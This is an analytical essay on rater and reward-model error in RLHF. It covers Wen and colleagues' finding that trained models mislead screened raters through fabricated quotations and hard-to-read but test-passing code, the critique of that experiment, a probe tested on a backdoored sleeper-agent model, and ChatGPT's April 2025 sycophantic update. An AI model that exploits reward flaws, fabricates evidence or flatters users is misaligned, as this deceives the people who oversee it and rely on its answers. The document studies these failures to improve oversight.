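Rater error is the extra credit that raters consistently give by mistake. Reward model error is any further difference between the model's score and the score the raters would give.

The tax chatbot from the earlier example might develop two faults. Some answers contain garbled slang, which raters have never seen but would reject. Others contain false citations, which raters like. The reward model has not yet been trained on either fault and happens to score both one point above an ordinary correct answer. The developer then asks raters to compare each kind of faulty answer with a correct one.

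| | Score before, relative to a correct answer | Raters who prefer the faulty answer | Score after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garbled slang | +1.0 | 5% | −2.9 |
| False citation | +1.0 | 70% | +0.8 |

The retrained scores follow from the formula that reward models use to predict choices, so the reward model now matches the raters on both faults. Retraining has removed the reward model's own error, so the slang will disappear from the chatbot's answers. The raters' error remains, so the reward model still gives a false citation a higher score than a correct answer.

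More comparisons make the wrong score more precise. The estimated advantage of a false citation over a correct answer would probably fall between 0.4 and 1.3 points with 100 comparisons, and between 0.8 and 0.9 with 10,000. If the developer keeps the winner of each pair for the next round of training, the share of false citations grows by about 40% per round while they are rare, no matter how often the reward model is retrained.

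Retraining could still help indirectly, because raters who meet the same citation week after week may eventually look one up.

### Who measured the improvement

Bai and colleagues used another test that separates the two kinds of error. They divided their comparisons in half and trained a reward model on each half. They then trained a policy to maximize one model's score and used the other model to score the policy's answers.

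The two sets of scores stayed close for about the first 150,000 training samples. After that, the reward model used in training gave higher scores than the other one, a sign that the policy had begun to exploit errors specific to the training model. Larger reward models were more robust than smaller ones.

Comparing the two scores gives a useful warning without extra labels. But both halves of the data came from the same pool of crowdworkers, so both reward models would have learned any mistake they shared. Subtracting one score from the other cancels out quality and shared rater error, leaving only the difference between the two reward models' own errors. A policy that had learned to fool the crowdworkers could therefore raise both scores together.

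The evidence for weekly retraining has a similar weakness, because it shows a gain in approval from crowdworkers and from models that imitate them. Bai and colleagues report that retraining significantly improved the chatbot according to crowdworkers, and greatly improved the set of collected answers according to their own reward models. They also ran a controlled test with the amount of data held fixed, so the gain did not come simply from having more comparisons.

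Crowdworkers also preferred the retrained chatbot to professional writers about 57% of the time, though Bai and colleagues warned against reading this as a measure of real-world performance. Anthropic did use some tests with independent answers, including TruthfulQA, a set of questions that measures truthfulness. Its large models became more accurate on TruthfulQA after training on ratings, but they had not gone through the weekly updates, so the result is stronger evidence for RLHF in general than for retraining.

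Meta set aside 1,000 comparisons from every batch to test its reward models. On Meta's helpfulness tests, the helpfulness model predicted raters' choices 63% of the time. Its accuracy rose to 81% when raters had called one answer significantly better than the other, and was barely above chance when they saw almost no difference. Because the test pairs were new each week, Meta could use a falling score to detect that the reward model was out of date.

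Meta argued that, other things being equal, a more accurate reward model would lead directly to a better chatbot, because ranking answers is unambiguous. That is reasonable where raters judge well. In the tax example, the highest accuracy a reward model could reach on those pairs is 70%, which it would get by always predicting that the false citation wins.

Meta also left out comparisons in which the rater preferred an unsafe answer to a safe one. This removes choices that contradict the safety labels, but not those in which raters mistake a dangerous answer for a safe one.

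Meta did find one problem that its reward scores had not prevented. The third version of the chatbot was better overall than earlier ones but worse at writing poems that rhyme, which Meta's researchers noticed by reading its writing. Until then, each version had learned only from the answers of the version before it. The researchers added the best answers from all earlier versions to later rounds, and report that this dealt with the problem.

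### Choices that raters never see

The usefulness of fresh comparisons also depends on which answers the developer pairs. A rater who knows that a citation is false can penalise it only if the other answer has no false citation. If 10% of the chatbot's answers contain a false citation, 18% of random pairs contain exactly one such answer. That share rises to 50% when half of the answers have the fault, but falls below 10% when 95% do. A developer who waits until the fault is that common will learn less from each comparison, even with excellent raters.

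Llama 2's developers drew the two answers in each pair from different versions of the model, partly for variety. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, found that variety can be scarce even across many models. They measured how often a set of four answers to an everyday question included at least one reflecting traditional values, such as religion or deference to parents. The average across 21 models was 15% when they sampled the answers independently, and 60% when they asked for four answers with diverse values in a single request.

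They studied differences in values, which are not faults. But the same limit applies to exploits, since raters can't favour an honest answer that nobody shows them. The remedy may also work here. A developer could ask for answers that take different approaches, including one without any citations, which would give raters more useful pairs to compare.

### Attention tests in 2025

Zhang and colleagues used this method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset from Meta with more than 233,000 comparisons. They collected it in two waves in 2025 from 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Raters were told to follow their own opinions and ignore what the company might want. Choosing raters who agreed with researchers, as OpenAI did, would have defeated the purpose, because two careful raters could reasonably disagree.

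The researchers could still check whether people were paying attention. In the training phase, 9.4% of tasks were attention tests with only one relevant answer. A prompt might ask for an essay for a school science project, and the four answers would be an essay, a joke, a recipe and something about booking a Mediterranean cruise. Anyone who failed two or more tests lost the job.

A rater who answers at random fails such a test 75% of the time, so two tests would catch her just over half the time. Zhang and colleagues also divided raters into groups of 500, and a group could start the main work only after passing at least 85% of its tests. A group in which a fifth of the raters answered at random would just meet that standard if everyone else passed every test, so the individual limit mattered too.

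These questions are deliberately much easier than OpenAI's planted bugs. Almost any attentive person can tell an essay from a recipe. Passing shows that a rater reads the answers, but it is almost no evidence of whether she would notice a subtle error in the essay.

The written explanations were a more thorough check. Raters had to explain their choices during training and for 28% of judgments in the main phase. Auditors graded samples of these explanations as high, medium or low quality, and at least 85% had to be medium or better before a group could move on. The team later removed people who repeatedly gave poor explanations, copied and pasted them, or seemed to have used AI to write them. Across the project, it removed more than 350 raters for failing several checks.

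A rater's explanation can reveal a blind spot that her choice alone would hide. If a rater comparing tax answers writes that she preferred one because it cited the law, an auditor might wonder whether she had looked up the citation. But the auditor would have to consider whether her reason was sound, as well as whether it was clear and detailed. Otherwise, a rater who thoughtfully explains why a false answer convinced her could easily get a high grade.

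Community Alignment is unusually well documented, but it is a research dataset and doesn't show how companies check the raters behind their commercial chatbots. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how developers choose values and data for their models, looked for accounts of how they use human preferences in training. It found that Meta explained in *Llama 2* how it turned comparisons into a reward model, including which public datasets it mixed in, but as of August 2025 it found no such information in the follow-up work.

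## Screened raters misled by a trained model

Testing whether training makes raters miss more faults requires tasks with definite answers and raters who judge a model's outputs from before and after the training. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran this experiment with screened raters in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. Their models were right about as often after training as before, but the raters accepted many more of the wrong answers.

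Other researchers have since found serious faults in how Wen and colleagues trained one of the models. These faults weaken the claim that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead people. They matter less for whether screening protects raters, because the raters still saw the outputs and accepted them.

### Truth, human judgment and the training signal

Wen and colleagues separate three kinds of reward:

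- The oracle reward records whether an output is actually correct. Establishing this usually takes experts with plenty of time, so developers can't afford it on a large scale.
- The human reward is the verdict of an individual rater, usually with a time limit.
- The training reward is the automatic score that the policy learns from, usually the output of a reward model that imitates raters.

Training directly raises only the training reward. In OpenAI's summarization project, the garbled summaries earned a high training reward but a low human reward, because raters could tell something was wrong. Wen and colleagues looked for a worse case, in which the training reward and the human reward both rise while the oracle reward stays the same. Their policies were not trained on the raters' verdicts, so they could mislead raters only if tricks that raised the automatic training reward also fooled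 people.

"Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF" calls this "U-Sophistry" (the U is for "unintended") to distinguish it from experiments in which researchers instruct or train a model to deceive.

### Reading questions and programming problems

The reading task uses QuALITY, a set of questions about passages that average about 5,000 tokens, or somewhat under 4,000 words. Groups of three to five people with no time limit had already settled the correct answers. Wen and colleagues kept two options for each question, the correct one and the most popular wrong one. The model picks an option and writes an argument for it.

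The programming task uses APPS, a set of difficult Python problems. The problems have an average of 34 unit tests each, and each test pairs an input with the expected output. A program counts as correct only if it passes all the tests for its problem.

Wen and colleagues used two small models with about 7 billion parameters each, Llama 2 for reading and DeepSeek-Coder for programming. They first trained each model to imitate example answers, which produced the "before" version, and then used reinforcement learning to raise the training reward.

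The researchers tried two reward models for the reading task. A task-specific one was trained on people's verdicts on the same kind of question and argument, and a general one was trained on about 39,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a public website where users choose between two models' answers.

For programming, the researchers had too few human verdicts to train a reward model, so they wrote a rule to imitate raters. In a pilot study, people often checked programs by writing simple tests, 2.4 per program on average. The rule therefore rewarded a program for passing the two easiest tests for its problem, those that the starting model's programs passed most often.

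### Choosing the raters

For the reading task, Wen and colleagues hired 45 native English speakers through Upwork, a freelancing site. Most were teachers, writers, editors and students. For the programming task, they hired 20 people, mainly computer science and electronic engineering students who knew Python.

Each candidate judged ten practice items and explained every verdict. On the reading task, the researchers dropped people with very low accuracy, especially those who agreed with whatever argument they read. On the programming task, they dropped people who seemed to be submitting text from ChatGPT and people who gave a program input in the wrong format and then blamed the program for failing. This left 35 readers and 10 programmers.

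The screening removed half the programmers, and it targeted the right habit in the readers. But ten items are too few to show much about how well a person detects faults. If five of the ten were faulty, even a perfect score would be consistent with a false approval rate of up to 45%.

Wen and colleagues don't say which model wrote the practice items. If the starting model wrote them all, the screening tested candidates only on the old faults, as ordinary known-answer questions would. If the trained model wrote some, the raters had already practised on the new faults and still missed many of them.

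In the main study, the raters judged both models' outputs on 250 questions from each task. Readers had three minutes per question, with the passage on screen. Programmers had ten minutes and could run the program on their own tests, but couldn't paste the code into a chatbot. Raters didn't know which model had produced an output, and none saw the same question twice. They earned more money for correct verdicts.

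### More approval without more correct answers

The results were similar for all three training rewards.

| | Reading, task-specific reward model | Reading, general reward model | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in the share of outputs that raters approved | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Raters' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| False approval rate | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |
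| Raters who made more errors after training | 71% | 76% | 90% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three. *The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical paper that uses the result as an example, reports that correctness fell by 1.8 points with the general reward model.

Wen and colleagues calculated the false approval rates only on questions that both versions of the model got wrong, so the rise can't come from the trained model failing on a different set of questions. Each rate is based on about 100 questions, which gives a margin of error of roughly ten points. The programming result is the least certain statistically because only ten people took part, though nine of them got worse.

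The reading questions have two options, so someone who guesses is wrong half the time. After the model was trained with the task-specific reward model, the raters were wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than guessing.

However, the readers had not done much better than chance even before the model was trained. At an ordinary reading speed of about 250 words a minute, a person reads some 750 words in three minutes, around a fifth of an average passage. The programmers did better at first, but their accuracy fell from 69% to 54%. Neither group resembles the tax raters in the earlier example, who caught 95% of known faults. The experiment shows that mediocre raters got worse, but not whether excellent raters would have.

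The raters don't seem to have become careless. Programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds on average, compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests, which were also more varied. Readers used their full three minutes with both versions, so their times can't show whether they were trying harder.

Raters also gave their confidence in each output. Readers accepted more of the trained model's wrong answers with 100% confidence, while programmers accepted its wrong programs mostly with 75% confidence. Wen and colleagues suggest the programmers knew the problems were hard and hesitated to call any program bug-free.

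These confidence levels aren't reliable as probabilities because the payments rewarded overstating confidence. A programmer who thought her verdict had an even chance of being right would earn, on average, $5 for claiming full confidence, $3 for claiming 75%, and $2 for saying she was unsure. Many chose 75% anyway, which suggests they were not simply maximising their pay.

### A queue at the cinema

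One of the programming problems shows how a wrong program could get past a careful rater. People are queuing for cinema tickets that cost 25 roubles. Each person has one note worth 25, 50 or 100 roubles, and the clerk starts with no money. The program has to decide whether the clerk can serve everyone in order and give the right change. A straightforward solution keeps count of the clerk's 25- and 50-rouble notes.

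The starting model's program instead looks at the notes of the one or two people just ahead in the queue. Nobody is ahead of the first person, so the program looks up a position before the start of the list. Wen and colleagues describe this as an out-of-range error, one of the mistakes their raters often looked for first. (Python would usually wrap round to the end of the list, so the clerk might give change from a note he hasn't received yet.) The rater easily rejected the program.

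The trained model's program is also wrong, but it doesn't contain this slip. It first checks that the person at the front has a 25-rouble note, and it confirms that a position exists before looking two places back. It still decides partly from the people just ahead, although the clerk might have received the notes he needs from somebody much earlier. The rater had no obvious slip to go on, so she wrote five tests, and she accepted the program when it passed them all.

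She probably tested short queues, since raters in the pilot study avoided complicated inputs. In a short queue, the people just ahead are often the only ones who could have supplied the change, so a faulty program can easily give the right answer.

In another example, the trained model's program passed all four of a rater's tests, and the rater was certain it was correct. The program passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's own tests for that problem. If the rater's tests had been a random sample of the benchmark's, the program would have had about a 0.5% chance of passing all four. Wen and colleagues chose this case as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often such a large gap occurs.

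The trained model's wrong programs were also harder to read. They had fewer helper functions (small named pieces of code that each handle part of a task) and more complicated branching. In one case, the starting model's program passed 58.1% of the benchmark's tests and the trained model's passed 32.6%. The rater rejected the better program because she could see from its clear layout that a condition was missing. She couldn't follow the worse program, so she relied on three tests, all of which it passed.

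It is sensible for a programmer who can't follow a program in ten minutes to test it by running it. These tests usually exposed the starting model's wrong programs at the first attempt, but they became less informative because the training rewarded programs for passing tests much like them.

### Better arguments for wrong answers

On the reading task, both versions of the model invented evidence, but the trained version did so more convincingly. One question asked about the effect of redirecting money towards open-access journals, which are free to read. Both versions wrongly answered that publishers would receive more funds. The trained version supported this answer with what looked like quotations, including estimates that open access would add $1.7 billion a year to the British economy and $16 billion to the American one.

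Wen and colleagues classify this evidence as fabricated. The rater accepted it, explaining that the "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct". But the figures are about national economies, so they wouldn't show that publishers gain even if they were real. A rater could have noticed this without searching the passage.

The starting model's answers were often easy to reject. One answer defended one option at the start and the other at the end, and others used quotations unrelated to their conclusions. After training, the model's arguments were more consistent, and some used real quotations that only seemed to support the wrong answer. A rater who checked the passage for those quotations would have found them, so they are much like the false citations in the tax example.

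### Agreement without accuracy

Wen and colleagues also report that raters' verdicts on programs correlated more strongly with each other (0.63) than with the correct answers (0.49).

If raters made their mistakes independently, the correlation between two of them would be 0.49 × 0.49, or about 0.24. The actual correlation is much higher, so the raters must have shared many of their mistakes. The way they tested programs is a likely reason, because two people who both try a few small inputs will often accept the same faulty program.

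The rule that rewarded programs for passing two easy tests had a correlation of 0.59 with the raters' verdicts. By this measure, it predicted a rater's verdict almost as well as another rater's verdict did, and better than the correct answer did.

### A detector that worked on deliberate deception

A developer who can't rely on raters might try to detect faulty outputs from the model's internal activity. Researchers at Anthropic had built such a detector, called a probe. They had tested it on a "sleeper agent", a model that several of them had earlier helped train to write flawed programs when a trigger appeared in its instructions.

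The probe is trained on only two short exchanges, one in which an assistant says it is helpful and one in which it says it isn't. The difference in the model's internal activity between the two gives a direction, and the probe scores new outputs by how far they lie along it.

The probe reached an AUROC of 99.3% on the sleeper agent. AUROC is the probability that a detector ranks a randomly chosen faulty output as more suspicious than a randomly chosen good one, so guessing gives 50%. Wen and colleagues tried the same approach on their trained programming model, but replaced the simple direction with a small neural network. They searched over many settings and reported the best result, which was still little better than guessing.

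The sleeper agent had learned to behave differently when a trigger was present, and the probe may have detected that switch. The programming model had no trigger and no instruction to write bad code. It may have produced right and wrong programs in much the same way, without internally representing which were wrong. Wen and colleagues conclude only that the two kinds of misleading behaviour can be inherently different.

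### Whether the reading model could have learned to be right

Wen and colleagues describe their training as a standard RLHF pipeline. Their list of the policy's training inputs on the reading task casts doubt on this, because it includes the question and the answer options but doesn't mention the passage.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examined the code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. They had wanted to build on the experiment, but became suspicious when the models they trained chose the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. Even the starting model that Wen and colleagues had published chose B for 88.5% of questions.

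The code gave the policy only about the first 480 tokens of each passage, less than a tenth of the average length. When Chandna and colleagues checked with GPT-4o, 86% to 89% of the questions could not be settled from the shortened passages. A policy that answered every answerable question correctly and guessed the rest would be right only about 56% or 57% of the time. The starting model was already right roughly 52% of the time, so the policy had little room to improve by giving correct answers.

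The reward models had a related problem, because they received the question, the options and the argument but none of the passage. They could reward an argument for sounding well supported but couldn't check whether a quotation was real. They also couldn't detect whether the policy had enough information to answer the question, which it usually didn't.

Chandna and colleagues first reproduced the original pattern with the general reward model: the training reward rose while accuracy fell slightly. They then gave the full passage to both the policy and the reward model, which required a newer model, Llama 3.1, that can process much longer texts. They also had the policy explain its reasoning before choosing an answer, and changed the reward model's instructions. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%.

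Some of the improvement could have come from the newer model or the new instructions, so the researchers also ran the new version with the passages shortened again. Accuracy stayed close to chance, which suggests that access to the passage produced most of the gain. But accuracy no longer fell as the training reward rose, so the original pattern also depended on the older model, the older instructions, or both. The researchers didn't have enough computing time to separate the effects of the model and the instructions.

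### What the corrected run leaves open

Chandna and colleagues' run shows that a policy with the necessary information can learn to be right more often. They didn't show the corrected model's answers to people, so the run doesn't establish whether the remaining wrong answers are easier or harder to catch.

The corrected model could become much better overall while raters miss a larger share of its remaining wrong answers. Suppose its false approval rate, the share of wrong answers that raters accept, rose from 46.7% to 70.2%, as it did in the original experiment with the general reward model. Before training, 51% of answers are wrong and raters accept 46.7% of those, so 24% of all answers are wrong but approved. After training, 28% are wrong and raters accept 70.2% of those, so the total would fall to 20%.

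This is the same pattern as in the tax chatbot's two rounds of training, but the figures are hypothetical. A model that has learned to quote the passage accurately might also be easier to check when it is wrong. Showing the corrected model's wrong answers to a new group of screened raters would show whether this is true, but nobody appears to have done it.

### The reply from Wen and colleagues

Wen and colleagues replied that the flaws in the reward models were part of the design. They had withheld the passage from the task-specific reward model to imitate people who don't have time to check a long text. They also pointed out that widely used training software often shortens inputs, and that companies with less computing power than the largest AI developers may have the same problem. They stood by the word "unintended" because they had not instructed or trained the model to deceive anyone,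 though they accepted that intention is a matter of degree.

The argument about the reward model is partly convincing. A rater with three minutes can't read the whole passage, so a reward model that can't see it crudely imitates her. But unlike the reward model, she can still look up one suspicious quotation. Chandna and colleagues add that an earlier study cited in the reply gave its judges other help, including a tool that checked whether quotations were genuine. They also object that the paper never mentioned withholding or shortening the passages.

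The reply is less convincing about the text withheld from the policy. Raters' time pressure doesn't justify hiding most of a story from the model that has to answer questions about it. Some developers may do this by accident, but most would treat it as a bug and fix it.

The disagreement matters because other researchers have used the experiment as evidence about normal training. *The Policy Cliff*, for example, presents it as strong support for the idea that RLHF can push a model into a persuasive but untruthful style. A commenter on *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?*, a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong, says that people often cite the original paper as a natural example of misalignment, which is no longer a safe description of the reading task.

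The human results are still useful for judging rater checks. Raters who had passed a screening test accepted far more wrong answers from one version of a model than from another, on the same questions and under the same conditions. An unusual training set-up explains how the model became so persuasive, but the raters still made these mistakes. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead, but they dispute how much can be learned from this experiment about the strength of that incentive in ordinary training.

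### How well the programming result holds up

The programming experiment has milder versions of the same problems. Chandna and colleagues found that 30% to 35% of problem descriptions exceeded the policy's input limit, so the policy received only the beginning of them. Its programs were also limited to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code that people find hard to read. They say they would be somewhat surprised if these limits explained most of the effect, but they did not retrain the model without them.

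The training rule is also a concern because it rewarded programs for passing two easy tests. The raters relied on easy tests too, so it is unsurprising that the trained model got better at passing the raters' tests. A reward model trained on real verdicts might also have penalised other things that raters notice, such as confusing code.

Still, the raters didn't have to behave like the rule. They could read the code, write harder tests or reject anything they didn't understand, and they had a financial reason to do so. Their false approval rate rose by 18 points anyway. This is fairly good evidence that raters become less reliable when training rewards outputs for passing checks like theirs, but much weaker evidence about how often RLHF from real human verdicts has that effect.

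### Training on the true answer

To test whether reinforcement learning itself made the outputs misleading, Wen and colleagues also trained models on the oracle reward, which is given only for a correct answer or a program that passes every test. Raters then judged these models' outputs on 160 of the original 250 questions.

Correctness rose, while approval rose only slightly or fell. The false approval rate rose much less than with the imperfect rewards. On the programming task, the raters' confidence also matched the results better. On the reading task, training did not reward persuasive arguments, so raters more often said they were unsure. Wen and colleagues conclude that flaws in the training reward caused most of the misleading behaviour.

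Even a perfect training reward might not make outputs easy to check. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024) reports that training a model only to reach correct solutions made those solutions hard to evaluate for people with limited time. Wen and colleagues also saw signs of this in the uncertainty of raters on the reading task. An unclear correct answer is a smaller problem than a convincing wrong one, but it can still lead raters to reject good work.

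*Prover-Verifier Games* also supports the disputed claim that tricks learned against an automatic judge can fool people. A "sneaky" prover model produced flawed solutions, and a smaller model tried to detect the flaws. Over successive rounds, the flaws became subtler and people judged the solutions less accurately. The researchers intended the prover to mislead, so this result can't show that misleading behaviour arises by accident.

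The same training also produced a "helpful" prover, and people judged its solutions more accurately in the later rounds. However, it solved fewer problems than a model trained on correctness alone. A developer might therefore help raters by changing what the model writes, which none of the usual checks on raters can do.

### Rushed raters and newer evidence

The time limits probably made the raters easier to mislead. The contractors who reviewed code for OpenAI's CriticGPT experiments took about 50 minutes per program, five times as long as Wen and colleagues allowed. But Wen and colleagues note that much of the feedback companies use comes from anonymous visitors who spend perhaps a minute on each judgment. The raters in their study were better prepared and had much more time than those visitors.

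Wen and colleagues did not vary the time limit or compare raters of different ability, so their data can't show how much more time a person would need to avoid being misled by the trained model. They also asked raters only whether each output was right or wrong. Raters might have done better if they had been required to identify the sentence in the passage that proved an answer, because they couldn't have just accepted a quotation that looked relevant.

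People can miss many errors even when no model has been trained against their judgments. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (2026) tested 86 Python programmers on assertions, which state what should be true when a program runs. The programmers judged 74% of correct assertions accurately but only 49% of incorrect ones, and were about equally confident in both. In the Wen experiment, therefore, only the rise of 18 to 24 points in false approval rates over the starting models should be attributed to training, not the full rates.

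Later work gives some indirect support for that rise. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) found that RLHF raised the share of responses with a perfect evaluator rating to more than 80%, but also increased all four kinds of misleading language the paper measured, including empty rhetoric and unverified claims. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) reports that wrong answers became more persuasive to AI judges while accuracy stayed the same. Neither paper repeats the Wen experiment's main comparison, in which screened people judge a model's answers to the same questions before and after training.

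## The ChatGPT update of April 2025 that passed its tests

Wen and colleagues studied small models and 45 hired raters. In April 2025, a similar problem appeared in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used every week. OpenAI had trained a new version partly on users' approval, and it flattered them. This version had done well in the company's tests, but OpenAI withdrew it within days.

### The release and the rollback

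According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began releasing the update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users quickly noticed that it praised almost anything. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that one user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". OpenAI says the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

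On the night of Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model.

Researchers call this fault sycophancy, which Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes as tailoring answers to quirks of the people judging them, so that the answers look better without being better. Here the judges were ChatGPT's users, and a compliment could win their approval without improving the answer.

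### How the new reward changed the balance

OpenAI trains its models on several rewards at once. Some measure whether an answer is correct, helpful or safe, and others whether users like it. The April update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's answers. These ratings are useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

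OpenAI also says that each change had looked beneficial on its own. An invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose the main signal scores a frank answer one point above a flattering one, while the thumbs signal scores the flattering answer three points above the frank one. If the thumbs signal has a weight w and the main signal has the rest, the frank answer leads by

(1 − w) × 1 − w × 3 = 1 − 4w.

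Two changes might each raise w from zero to 15%. Either change alone leaves the frank answer 0.4 points ahead. Together they raise w to 30%, which puts the flattering answer 0.2 points ahead. Developers who tested each change separately would find no problem.

OpenAI hasn't published the real weights, but its employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries much the same story, that the company had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked.

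### What each review could detect

OpenAI tested the combined model before releasing it. Its offline evaluations use fixed sets of prompts to measure skills such as maths and coding, as well as chat performance, personality and general usefulness. The results generally looked good, and they may well have been accurate, since a model can solve equations correctly and still flatter people. None of OpenAI's pre-release tests tracked sycophancy. The company was researching related problems, including emotional reliance, but had not made that research part of the release process.

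The safety evaluations that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users, such as someone seeking help with a crime. OpenAI also tested answers to high-stakes questions about topics like suicide and health. Neither set of tests covered a user who wants praise for a bad business plan. OpenAI had some tests for deception and false claims, but used them mainly to track progress. It reserved red teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour, for its most advanced models and for risky new products, and it expected this update to be fairly subtle.

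The next check was an A/B test, which gives a small group of users the new version and compares their reactions with those of other users. OpenAI looked at thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the company tested a handful of candidates this way, and users preferred the answers of the one it later released, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back every day.

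The A/B test probably measured those preferences correctly. But OpenAI had also trained the model to earn thumbs-up ratings, so a flattering model was likely to do well on the test. This made the test a poor check on the new reward.

Flattery is also hard to recognise in one conversation. If ten people describe ten business plans and ChatGPT calls them all promising, each person sees only one compliment, which might be deserved. Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up*, admits that she enjoyed the chatbot's praise for her ideas until she began to wonder whether it would ever call them second-rate. The repeated praise became much easier to see when users posted their conversations on social media.

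The complaints don't prove that most users disliked the update, because they came from the most vocal ones. Lambert (2025) wonders in *Sycophancy and the art of the model* whether the new version was a better assistant for most purposes and failed only at personal reflection and debate. If so, the A/B test correctly measured what people liked, and OpenAI's mistake was to treat their approval as enough reason to release the model.

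### The experts who thought something was off

OpenAI also asked experienced staff to talk to the model without a fixed list of questions, which the company calls a "vibe check". The testers can follow up anything that seems odd, so they can find faults that nobody has written a test for. But this produces impressions instead of scores, and impressions are difficult to weigh against favourable test results.

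Some testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI says the testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries give a somewhat different account, reporting that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the model too eager to validate users and had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

Both accounts could be true if the team's discussion never reached the formal review. But if staff had already named the problem, OpenAI could easily have checked their suspicion by giving the old and new versions the same hundred bad business plans and counting how many each one praised.

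OpenAI released the update because users had liked it, and later said this was the wrong call. Lambert has some sympathy for the company. He estimates it had hundreds of measurements to consider, and says researchers naturally trust what they can measure over a gut feeling.

A vague warning can still be worth acting on. Suppose one update in ten is too flattering, and experts complain about 80% of the flattering updates and 30% of the others. A complaint then raises the probability that an update is too flattering from 10% to 23%. If OpenAI cancelled every update that drew a complaint, about three in four of the cancelled updates would not have been too flattering. But 23% is easily high enough to justify another few days of testing.

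A good A/B result would, if anything, be evidence that an update flatters users. If 90% of flattering updates do well in A/B tests, compared with 60% of other updates, a good result raises the probability that an update is flattering from 23% to 31%. On these figures, OpenAI should have become more worried about flattery when it learned that users liked the new version.

Nobody knows how often the experts' unease predicts trouble, because OpenAI had made only five major updates of this kind to GPT-4o in about a year, which is too few to tell. In *Evaluation blind spots and eliciting moving targets*, Jessica Hullman accepts that experts may notice subtle changes better than benchmarks or crowds do, but she doubts that their judgments are stable or reliably indicate how risky an update is.

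### A known fault that no test covered

Researchers had known about sycophancy for years. Hill and Valentino-DeVries note that one researcher warned about "sycophant models" in 2021 and that Anthropic developed a test for sycophancy in 2022. Sharma and colleagues studied the problem in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), which Lambert says people often call the seminal paper. OpenAI also tells its models not to be sycophantic in a section of its Model Spec, the public document that sets out how they should behave.

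Sycophancy still counted as a new exploit for the April update because the release tests didn't cover it. This kind of gap is easier to close than one left by a fault nobody has thought of, because OpenAI could have checked that each rule in the Model Spec had a test.

The written rule was still useful after the release because it made it easier to tell a mistake from a design choice. Lambert reports that some respected people in AI believed OpenAI had made ChatGPT flattering on purpose and reversed course only because of the backlash. He disagrees, noting that OpenAI had explicitly written in its Model Spec that it didn't want this behaviour.

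### How far the case applies to paid raters

The April update is not an example of gold questions failing, because the people who approved of the model were customers whom OpenAI had not trained or tested as raters. Many of their questions had no single correct answer. OpenAI says that its main reward signal had previously kept sycophancy under control. If that signal relied partly on trained raters, as it did in OpenAI's earlier models, the case is some evidence in favour of trained raters.

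Customers may also be easier to flatter than paid raters. Lambert quotes John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, who thinks sycophancy probably arises when the same person writes the prompt and judges the answer. A paid rater who reads a stranger's business plan has no personal reason to enjoy hearing that it is brilliant. But some raters do judge replies to their own messages, as crowdworkers did in Anthropic's early work.

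Part of the lesson does apply to paid raters. If a company's fixed tests don't check for a fault that people like, asking people whether they liked the result won't reveal it either.

### The argument over adding tests

After the rollback, OpenAI added sycophancy tests to its release process. It also promised to block launches over problems such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality, even if the only evidence was qualitative and the A/B tests looked good. It planned to let volunteers try models early and to improve its tests of whether models follow the Model Spec. By September 2026, according to OpenAI's safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, the company required the model to pass an alignment evaluation before staff could use it.

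Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, welcomed OpenAI's openness but thought it had learned too narrow a lesson, because a new test for sycophancy would not catch other untested faults. He wanted the company to brainstorm what might go wrong next, write tests for those problems, and test everything in the Model Spec. He also wanted to give the expert testers a veto, so that if they collectively objected, anyone who still wanted to launch would have to convince them first.

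OpenAI had partly accepted this argument. It had said in an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it would expand its tests to find problems beyond sycophancy. Mowshowitz recognised OpenAI's promise to act on qualitative warnings as a form of veto. The new sycophancy test was also clearly worth having, because each update involves fresh training and a fault that OpenAI has fixed can return. CrowdFlower's cycle of audits and new gold questions was useful for a similar reason.

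Testing every rule in the Model Spec would probably have caught the April problem, but it can't catch a fault that breaks no written rule. Brainstorming would add cases, but only those that somebody at the company can imagine. Hullman compares the process to a game of whack-a-mole, because each new kind of feedback in training may force developers to recheck the whole model. She also expects the criteria to change as people find new uses for chatbots. For example, OpenAI says that people had begun using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than a year earlier.

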